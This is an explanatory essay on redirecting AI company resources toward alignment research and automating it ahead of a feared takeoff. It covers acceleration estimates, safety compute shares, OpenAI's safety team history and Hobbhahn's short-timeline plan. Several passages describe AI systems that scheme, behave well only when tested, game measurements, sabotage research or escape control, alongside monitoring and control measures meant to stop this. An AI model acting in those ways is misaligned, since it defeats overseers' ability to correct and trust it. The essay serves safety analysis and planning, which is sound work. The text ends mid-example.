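# Shifting AI research toward alignment, and using AI to do it, when a crisis is expected soon

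## What would a shift toward alignment involve, and what crisis is expected?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when they cannot check its behaviour, which is the hard part. If a developer gives an AI system several weeks of programming, for example, it will write far more code than anyone will read, so the developer depends on it having the right aims. A shift toward alignment is a decision by AI companies, governments or funders to move resources from making AI systems more capable to making them safe. People who want this shift soon believe that dangerous systems may be a year or two away, and some propose that AI systems do much of the safety work.

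### The work and what it consumes

Safety research is all research meant to make AI less likely to cause serious harm. Alignment research is the part of it that works on an AI's aims. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment that is safety research but not alignment research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do, studied AI agents, which carry out long tasks step by step on their own. A second model read each agent's actions and flagged any agent that was pursuing another task besides the assigned one, and the researchers measured how the flagging depended on the relative strength of the two models. A good monitor can prevent harm, but it does not change the agent's aims. An alignment researcher might instead train an agent to admit its failed steps even where no grader would notice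 them, then test whether it stays honest on tasks unlike the ones in training.

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. For example, a team might try fifty variants of a training method to find one that reaches the same test score with half the chips. In automated alignment research, AI agents do most of the alignment work, from proposing ideas to running experiments. A researcher might ask agents for ways to tell when a model is lying. The agents would then suggest methods, write the code, train small models to test the methods on, and report which method detected the most lies.

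All of this draws on compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which companies use for experiments, for training and for serving customers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sorts a company's compute into AI research and development, safety research and "external inference", which means running finished models for customers. A company can also move skilled staff and AI labour (the work of its agents, which itself runs on compute) to alignment research. Calendar time can't be moved between departments, so a company or a government can give alignment research more of it only by delaying the systems that the research has to be ready for.

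These four do not convert freely into one another. An experiment that follows a model through a month of continuous use takes a month on any number of chips. More chips allow more such experiments to run in parallel, which is useful if there are enough questions worth asking and enough people to interpret the results. AI labour has a similar limit. If agents do a fraction *f* of a project *s* times faster and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole project goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). If coding is half the work and agents make it four times faster, the project goes 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would only go twice as fast. Reassigning staff also involves delays. An engineer who has spent years making training cheaper knows the systems well but still has to learn which alignment questions are open and which results in the field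 to distrust.

### The expected crisis

The expected crisis would start inside the AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. As models improve, they do more of the research that produces the next models, so each generation arrives sooner after the last. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The study of each new model may not speed up as much, because some of it requires waiting to see what the model does and some requires human judgement. Developers could then end up using models they don't yet understand to build the next ones.

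This could lead to a loss of control once AI systems can sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves, a stage described in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Developers ordinarily fix a faulty model by retraining or replacing it, but past that stage the faulty model would do the retraining. Amodei wants compulsory outside testing for four risks, including loss of control and automated research, the latter because it could accelerate the others. He wrote in a September 2026 essay that self-improvement without checks could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, as reported by Chan and Huamani (2026) for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Nobody has seen the whole sequence happen, but there are now data on its first step, AI speeding up AI research.

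The takeoff period is the time in which this speedup takes place, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, has defined milestones within it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, the "Automated Coder", as reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

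### Evidence that it is near

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They had internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

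That figure is a measurement, but it depends on the method, and other defensible analyses of the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from all developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the higher figure would still hold. METR judges overall that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but its staff would not be surprised by 1.3 or by 3.

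The cause of the acceleration matters more for the feared loop than its size does, but the evidence about the cause is thinner. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI, but calls this a guess. Anthropic's researchers also told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of model training, which it cannot yet do to any great extent. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence could also be interpreted in several ways.

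Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains this threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. On November 2 the company told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards (Ghosts in the Machine, *Anthropic*, 2026). On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The November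 10 statement is a company's forecast about itself, made in a share prospectus, which serves marketing as well as disclosure. But it is not easy to dismiss as salesmanship, because METR had reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already.

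The forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's doubling and its guess that AI supplied 80% of it, and derives a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone (on a multiplicative scale, 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74). Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The update then estimates in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

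| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
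| Run the group's full model and keep the runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters now think this system will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65%. These forecasts are judgements, and they are not independent of METR's, which the group names as its largest single source. If the 80% were 40%, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3 and the dates would have to change. The group has changed its dates before. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it hardly changed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the group's best-known work, is named after the year they then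 thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later.

METR and the AI Futures Project estimate the speed of AI progress, but their figures are not evidence that faster progress ends in a loss of control. That fear rests on argument. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave a well-known version of the argument in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He described two dangers: capable AI systems may pursue what people can measure at the expense of what people want, and training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. The essay does not give evidence for any particular date.

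### Reasons to expect a slower course

Most of the numbers above come from tasks with clear answers, which a program or another model can grade. Research also includes messier work, such as deciding which result to believe or which project to drop, and METR acknowledges that the acceleration may not extend to it. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that models score near the top and further gains hardly register. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

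Direct evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers also varies widely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times and an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which staff reported an average of 4 times. METR thinks its own figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The self-reported figure may well be too high. If coding is half the work, the formula given earlier converts the lowest and highest of these figures into project speed-ups of 1.02 and 1.6 times. Even 1.6 is below 1.7, and it covers only labour, while progress also depends on chips for experiments. METR's guess about AI's share therefore requires that AI now help a good deal with work other than coding, which may be true but is not established by the coding figures.

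An acceleration can also have a one-time cause. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures of capability. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* traces the speed-up to "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. They do not account for METR's result, because the first of them appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period. But Epoch AI's finding shows that a change of method can look, for a year or so, like a self-reinforcing loop, and METR believes that causes other than AI influenced the acceleration of late 2025. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* found that the length of coding task models can complete was doubling every three and a half months, but it notes that this pace may be temporary, or that models may saturate the benchmarks without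 becoming generally capable.

However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even the latest date in the table, mid-2028, is only about eighteen months away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence was two to three years off, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The case for 2027 rests on one company's partly secret data and could easily be wrong by a year or two. That would give alignment researchers more time, though perhaps only enough for a few rounds of long experiments.

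### Three different responses

A company can do more alignment research, have AI do alignment research, or slow capability research, and it can do any one of these without the others. Public debate tends to conflate them.

An imaginary company has 100 units of compute and uses 5 for safety research, 60 for capability research and 35 to serve customers. A year later it has 200 units and uses 40 for safety, 100 for capability and 60 for customers. Safety research has eight times the compute, and its share has risen from 5% to 20%, which the managers could fairly call a shift. But compute for capability research has also grown by two thirds. Whether the company is safer depends on whether its alignment work is catching up with its capabilities.

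Using AI to do alignment research does not necessarily increase the amount of research done. A company could replace half its alignment staff with agents and produce no more than before. The idea is appealing because AI labour might grow as fast as the danger does, but the agents need compute, and somebody must be able to tell whether their results are right.

Slowing capability research, or "pacing", means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability. It doesn't necessarily produce any alignment research. For example, one stopgap that Lifland and colleagues consider would require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would stop models from improving but also leave safety researchers no compute for experiments. Delaying only large training runs would be less effective than it appears, because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime.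 Lifland warns that models could then improve suddenly when training resumed and those methods were put to use.

The second and third responses can also conflict. Agents good enough to do alignment research are a product of capability research, so halting it early leaves researchers with weaker assistants. Halting it late may leave them relying on assistants whose aims they have had no time to check.

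## How much effort goes to safety now?

Until September 2026, outsiders had no way to check how much the leading AI companies spent on safety research. On September 17, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The rest went to other research, most of which presumably makes models more capable.

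### What the 6% measures

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much research AI leads and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic tracks compute because how a developer divides it shows where the effort goes. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company also considers compute one of the easiest research inputs to verify. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, but the 6% is its own estimate.

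A classifier sorted the work into categories. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean-language summary, says an outside check would need the category definitions, published with the figure, and a second run of the classifier on a random sample of the work. The definitions matter because a lot of research is hard to categorize. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and also gives customers a better product. A classifier using a broad definition of safety would count the whole project as safety research.

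*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes regular compute disclosures, would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. If a third of Anthropic's safety compute went to such work, its safety share of research compute would fall from 6% to 4% under this rule. The paper illustrates its scheme with an invented company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 4% on research with minimal effects on capabilities. That 4% is 5.9% of the company's research compute, very close to Anthropic's figure. The example suggests that people who study the subject find a share of this size plausible, but because its numbers are invented, it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's figure.

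One week's figure also cannot show whether July was typical or whether the safety share is rising. The share changes as large training runs start and stop, even when safety researchers do the same work. If safety uses 6 out of 100 units of compute and a training run that uses 40 units ends, the share rises from 6% to 10% until something else uses those chips.

Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Park says it is the share of compute for AI-led research that went to safety, which would make that research twice as focused on safety as Anthropic's research overall. EconoTimes reports it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-led research, in which case it doesn't measure safety work.

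### Why compute can understate the effort

Safety research often needs less compute than training does, so its share of compute can be much smaller than its share of staff. A researcher who designs a test for deception, or who reads an agent's records to find out why it misbehaved, may work for weeks using few chips, while someone who compares ways of training a large model needs many chips for every attempt. If we assume, for illustration, that the average safety researcher uses a quarter as much compute as the average colleague in other research, then 6% of the compute would support about 20% of the researchers.

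The 6% may also leave out some of the compute used to run safety measures rather than develop them. According to Park, in August monitors checked all the actions of the agents working on Anthropic's systems, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the most heavily used internal platform alone. Whether the compute for this monitoring counts toward the 6% depends on the definitions. Dean and Larsen put the classifiers that check for misuse in a separate category, and in their hypothetical example these classifiers use as much compute as all the non-capability research.

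However, low use of compute does not prove that researchers need little of it. They may choose small experiments because they cannot get the chips for large ones. Some questions also require large models, such as whether a method that keeps a small model honest still works on the most capable one. OpenAI's former alignment staff complained of this kind of shortage, as described below. Compute will also become a better measure of effort as AI agents, which run on chips, do more of the research. A safety team made up mostly of agents could not account for 20% of the researchers with only 6% of the compute.

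### From research compute to all compute

Research is only one of the things a company does with its chips, so safety's share of all compute is smaller than 6%. The conversion is a multiplication:

safety's share of all compute = safety's share of research compute × research's share of all compute

The second factor is uncertain. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of who should give up compute for safety, cites the filing's description of Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic divides this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan also reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute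 spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. He does not name the developer there, but it appears to be Anthropic.

At most 27% of that company's compute spending therefore serves paying customers. The remaining 73% or more is not all research, because it can include free users and the staff's everyday use of AI. If research took 73% of all compute and safety took 6% of that, safety's share of the total would be 0.06 × 0.73, or about 4.4%. If research took 55%, the share would be 3.3%. It could not exceed 6% even if all compute went to research. These results are also approximate because the accounts measure money over a longer period, while the 6% measures compute in one week.

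Research also appears to have taken most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, with roughly $5 billion (about 71%) going to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. The split may have changed since then, as OpenAI now has many more users. The estimate also doesn't separate safety research from capability research, so it can't be used to calculate the share spent on safety.

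Gan's model starts from a company that puts 5% of all its compute into safety research, 50% into capability research and 45% into serving customers. Safety therefore gets 9% of the company's research compute, 1.5 times Anthropic's 6%. At that 6% share, Anthropic would have to use 83% of its compute for research to match the model's 5%. The model may therefore assume somewhat more safety research than even a company known for its interest in safety now devotes compute to.

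The sums are still large in absolute terms. The filing includes plans for Anthropic to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). If safety received 4.4% of the full amount, it would get about $25 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. If those five had half and each spent 4.4% of its compute on safety research, that would be about 2% of the world's AI compute.

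### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning AI systems more intelligent than people. The compute was to be used over four years. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the problem within the same four years by building an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then using a great deal of compute to run and improve it.

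OpenAI's promise could have meant very different amounts of compute. It might have meant that a fifth of the company's 2023 chips would work on alignment continuously until 2027. It might also have meant a fixed quantity, equal to a fifth of what all those chips could do in one year, or 5% of their capacity each year when spread over four years. Neither reading covered chips bought later, so alignment's share would shrink as the company bought more. Once OpenAI's total compute had grown tenfold, alignment would get 2% of it under the first reading and 0.5% under the second.

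OpenAI does not seem to have delivered even that. The team lasted less than a year, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said publicly that the company had neglected safety in favour of products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts come from people who were mostly unhappy with the company, and they do not give an exact share, but the people who were supposed to use the compute were well placed to notice that it was missing.

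The later history is one of repeated reorganisation. Miao (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, a Chinese article on the safety teams of the large AI companies, follows it up to the summer of 2026:

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The company forms the Superalignment team and makes the 20% pledge |
| May 2024 | It dissolves the team; Sutskever and Leike leave |
| September 2024 | It forms a Mission Alignment group under Joshua Achiam |
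| February 2026 | It disbands that group and moves the six members to research and product teams |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, leaves, as does Achiam; the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese |

Miao counts Heidecke as the sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years. Glaese, who had led alignment, became vice president for research and safety, which put safety in the same line of management as the development of new models.

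Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave two reasons for this change. He wanted safety staff to take part earlier and more directly in important decisions about models, products and releases. He also said that safety work had become harder than ever to coordinate because the company now trains models much faster and releases them more often. The first reason is a good one, because a separate team that receives a finished model can report a problem only after training is over, when the release date may already be fixed. A researcher who takes part in the training can change the data or the grading before the problem takes hold. The interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy gave a similar reason when he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, saying he wanted to align models during training.

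Under this arrangement, however, the same executives answer for both the speed of development and its safety, and they may find it easier to postpone a safety experiment than a release. Safety work also becomes harder to measure. A safety team with its own budget can say how much it was promised and how much it received, as members of the Superalignment team did. When safety staff work within model development, they share chips with their colleagues, and even the company may find it hard to say how much of a training run was safety work. OpenAI's organisation chart doesn't show whether the company is doing more or less safety research than in 2023.

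Departures are not a reliable measure either, because researchers who leave one lab can continue their safety work at another. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, where he built up the Alignment Science team. The team works on many of the same problems, including how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves and how AI could automate alignment research. Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's model policy research team, joined him in January 2026.

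Google DeepMind has kept a team, AGI Safety and Alignment, that concentrates on the long-term problem of severe harm from more advanced AI. Rohin Shah leads the team, which advertised several positions in July 2026. It belongs to a larger division that also includes the staff responsible for the safety training of current Gemini models. Having separate staff for the two jobs gives long-term work some protection from product deadlines, but it doesn't show how much compute the researchers get, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%.

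### The call for a third

Some researchers have proposed a much larger share. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their target covers spending on staff as well as chips, and "ethical use" includes more than safety research. A company could therefore be closer to a third by their definition than by its share of compute used for safety.

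The next table puts the shares on a common scale, assuming that research takes 73% of a company's compute and that compute is proportional to budget. Neither assumption is certain.

| Source | Share for safety | Kind of figure | Approximate share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6% of research compute | Company's estimate for one week | 4.4% |
| Gan's starting point | 5% of all compute | Assumption in a model | 5% |
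| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of the compute then secured | Pledge | 2% or 0.5% after tenfold growth |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | A third of research budgets | Recommendation | 24% |

Anthropic would need to multiply its safety share by more than five to reach a third of research compute. If its total research compute stayed the same, everything else would fall from 94 units to about 67, a cut of 29%. That would slow the other research by less than 29%, because a project with fewer chips can drop its least promising experiments first. In Gan's example, research speed varies with the square root of compute, so the cut would slow capability research by about 16%. His example also has compute doubling every six months, which would bring the other research back to 94 units in three months while safety kept its third.

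Three months is a modest delay if the danger is as serious as Anthropic believes, but the company may consider it damaging in a race. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for, among other things, using so much compute internally to accelerate AI research. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei describes this as ordinary business that began before he called for slowing the frontier. He argues that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it is among the leaders, and he lists sacrifices it has made for safety, such as strict biological safeguards and support for state regulation.

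His reply is a reason to keep capability research strong, and it shows that safety's share of compute misses some of what a company does for safety. But it does not explain why safety should get 6% rather than 10% or 20%. Anthropic has said it expects its published figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing, which suggests that the share reflects competition as well as the needs of the research.

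## Which alignment work comes first if time is short?

Extra compute and staff for alignment help only if they go to work that people can finish before the crisis. As it approaches, value therefore shifts from research that needs many sequential steps to research that developers can apply to current models.

The alignment researcher Nate Soares illustrated the difference between parallel and serial work with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people working in parallel could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which extra researchers can't shorten because each step needs the result of the last. With 26 years left, there is just enough time. Losing two of those years would leave too little time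 to finish the chains, even if researchers completed all the parallel work.

Soares considers studies of how current models behave easier to do in parallel, since many people can observe models at once. He considers theory more sequential. Progress on a theory may even have to wait for a new generation of researchers, who learn a half-finished framework while young enough to replace it. He concludes that calendar time is precious and that alignment researchers should not bring advanced AI closer. But his model has different implications for someone who cannot move the deadline. With two years left, nobody would finish a 25-year chain of work or even a five-year piece. Only work that comes in much smaller pieces would count, unless AI could complete the rest.

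Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI labour would ease this limit but not remove it. A training run, like a month-long experiment, has steps that must happen in order, and only an advance such as faster chips would shorten it. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model are easy to coordinate because they start with the same knowledge and can share their records, but they also share biases. Trammell's argument applies to capability research too, so these limits may slow the development of dangerous AI as well as alignment work.

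### What can be ready within a year

Long theoretical programmes and the training of newcomers lose the most value when time is short. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) estimates that a talented young person may need three to five years of study before making important progress. Training also takes time from experienced researchers, who could otherwise work on current models. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less in the 2027 case, and detailed plans for using existing techniques are worth most there.

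Useful work for a one-year deadline includes fixing problems in models, measuring them and preparing for them. A researcher who has trained an agent to report its failed steps might build a test that shows whether the next model hides its own. A company might decide in advance what its staff will do if they catch a model deceiving them.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends work that pays off within six to twelve months. He wants outside researchers to measure AI progress, the automation of research and the division of compute, and to investigate incidents from inside the companies. These measurements would lay the groundwork for a pause, which he thinks may be necessary in that time. He also wants some people to work on the alignment and control of the first automated researchers, in case no pause comes. ("Control" means preventing an AI from doing harm even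 if it is misaligned.)

### Hobbhahn's plan for a short deadline

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn considered what a company should do if it expected to build an AI by 2027 that could replace a top researcher, but would accept no more than three months' delay. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, or pretending to be aligned while pursuing other aims. His plan was a rough draft that he hoped would provoke better ones. It is still relevant, partly because Lifland and colleagues now expect automated researchers to surpass the best human ones in 2027.

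Hobbhahn deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. He assumed that alignment researchers would make no major breakthrough and would have only improved versions of their 2025 tools. He expected no important treaty and no big new law in the United States or Britain. He also assumed that the first AI to match top researchers would resemble existing models, though people might no longer be able to follow its written reasoning.

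Under these assumptions he set two minimum goals. One is to prevent outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and to prevent the model itself from escaping. The other is to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming. The company would then use this AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and use the results to make the next system safe.

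He divided the measures into two layers. The first contains what he considered indispensable:

- Developers should keep a model's written reasoning readable and true to its real reasons, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use or multiplies the cost of high-stakes use by five.
- They should monitor models' reasoning and actions for signs of dangerous behaviour.
- They should develop control methods that work even if a model is scheming and its reasoning is unreadable.
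- Researchers should find out when scheming arises, and whether punishing it removes it or teaches the model to hide it.
- All of this needs thorough tests, as well as strong physical and computer security.

The second layer includes better versions of current alignment training, more openness about safety plans and a stronger safety culture. It also includes fundamental research, such as interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves). Hobbhahn wanted this research to continue, but thought it was too risky to rely on a breakthrough within two or three years.

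The plan asks companies to publish their safety plans, apart from secrets, and to tell staff how much risk the leadership accepts. Leaders would agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause, and look for that evidence. Staff would test models during training as well as afterwards, and use new capabilities for safety first. Security teams would get new models about three months before customers do. Hobbhahn even suggested that, once AI did most of the development, it might be reasonable to dismiss the least trustworthy employees and give the others more compute.

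Hobbhahn admitted that these demands don't fit his starting point very well, since a company that refuses a longer delay may also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning. He also softened his claim that leaving out any first-layer measure would very likely lead to catastrophe. When a reader objected to it, he replied that he meant a risk well above what humanity should accept.

A more basic criticism is that the plan contains little about alignment itself. One reader argued in the comments that control works only until it fails, and that companies in a race might keep using a model they knew to be scheming. Neither monitoring nor control gives a model better aims, so the reader proposed training models strictly to follow instructions, which might be easier than giving them good values. Hobbhahn includes alignment training, but in the second layer and without much detail. His order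 makes sense if the first automated researchers are weak enough to contain, but if they soon become too capable for that, the company would depend on alignment methods it had treated as secondary.

Another reader, Akash, questioned the assumption that governments would not act. He thought it reasonable for one plan, but said it excludes work that could make governments act, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities to policymakers and preparing proposals for officials who suddenly become worried. He gave examples of abrupt changes in American policy, including the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. The omission matters because officials could grant the extra time that Hobbhahn's imaginary company refuses. Jurkovic, writing nearly two years later, considers campaigns for a slowdown or pause by far the most promising work for people without technical skills, and plausibly for many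 with them.

### What to do by hand now

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (April 2025), Hobbhahn urged researchers to start automating safety work with the models they already had. He distinguished automating a "pipeline", a procedure that people have already designed, from automating research, which includes coming up with the ideas. He thought many pipelines were ready for automation but was much more sceptical about automating research.

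Safety testing is one of his examples. AI models could already write large sets of short test questions. Researchers would next have them build complicated test environments, and later let agents continuously improve about a million of these while people decided which dangers to test for. Eventually the agents might choose the dangers too. If this pipeline existed before a new model arrived, the developer could use the new model in it and get better tests almost immediately.

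He gave several reasons for starting early. Improvements to physical security can take months or years, however much AI labour a company has. Changing an organisation's habits also takes time, as does persuading managers to release compute when every team wants it. Some work must also be done in a particular order. For example, a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only for the test, so researchers need a way to detect or prevent this before they rely on other test results.

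Hobbhahn expected later AI systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. It is meant to provide a head start of a few months or years, so that each model can help make the next one safer. He also wanted methods whose results improve predictably with more compute, and sketched a $2.5 million organisation to look for them. It would spend $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on compute for experiments and about $400,000 on a final series of runs, each twice as expensive as the last. If safety improved steadily across these runs, funders would pay for larger ones. If not, they would close the organisation or try again.

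*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the view, sometimes heard, that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", when AI can do it, and that present work is marginal. The case for leaving a project to later AI is strongest when the project is easy to specify and check. Suppose a project would take people twelve months now, while an AI that arrives in ten months could do it in one. Waiting gets the result a month sooner and leaves the staff free for other work. But if the AI arrives eight months late, the result comes seven months later than if people had started now.

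Such a delay is quite possible. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capability research has clearer signs of success and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecaster spent about a week on the question and warns that the model is very uncertain. Still, it would be risky to postpone safety work on the assumption that automated help will arrive before the danger.

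The value of human work also depends on whether AI adds to it or multiplies it. Suppose people produce 10 units of useful knowledge and AI then adds 100. If people had produced 20 units instead, the total would be 120 rather than 110. But if AI multiplies what people have done by eleven, the same extra 10 units raise the total from 110 to 220. Routine experiments are probably closer to the additive case, because an AI can run them again. A clear statement of an unsolved problem is closer to the multiplicative case, because it can guide thousands of later experiments.

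Good measurements have the same advantage. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups benchmark design with conceptual research, and thinks AI could automate the rest of experimental research without it. AI agents might then raise an alignment score long before they could tell whether it measured the right thing. Hobbhahn expects researchers to face thousands of AI proposals with little time to understand each, and some of the AI systems may try to game the measurements. He therefore wants people to prepare robust measurements now and write down well-defined projects for AI to carry out later.

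These arguments favour giving people the work that involves judgement or long waits, such as deciding what would count as success, collecting data over months and negotiating for compute. Developers can leave small variations of known methods to more capable AI, provided they have grounds to trust its research. For instance, interpretability researchers often train a second network to separate a model's internal signals, and an AI agent could compare many versions of that network. Inventing a wholly new approach to interpretability would be much harder to hand over.

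Theory is the hardest case. Some of Hobbhahn's readers objected that he had neglected it, and one warned that automating experiments without theoretical foundations could start recursive self-improvement before anyone had a framework that would hold for much more capable systems. This is a good reason to keep some theorists working, even on questions they cannot settle in a year. If they can state the remaining problem precisely, AI may be able to finish the work. Nobody knows which kinds of research AI will automate first, so it would be unwise to abandon whole fields on a guess.

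### An invented example

Suppose a team must divide a $10 million grant between two projects. The quick project will produce a better test for deception in one year. The longer one will produce a new training method in six years, which will be three times as valuable as the test if it is ready before the crisis. The team expects no crisis in the first year. It assigns probability *p* to an "early" crisis, meaning one that comes after the quick project is finished but before the longer one is.

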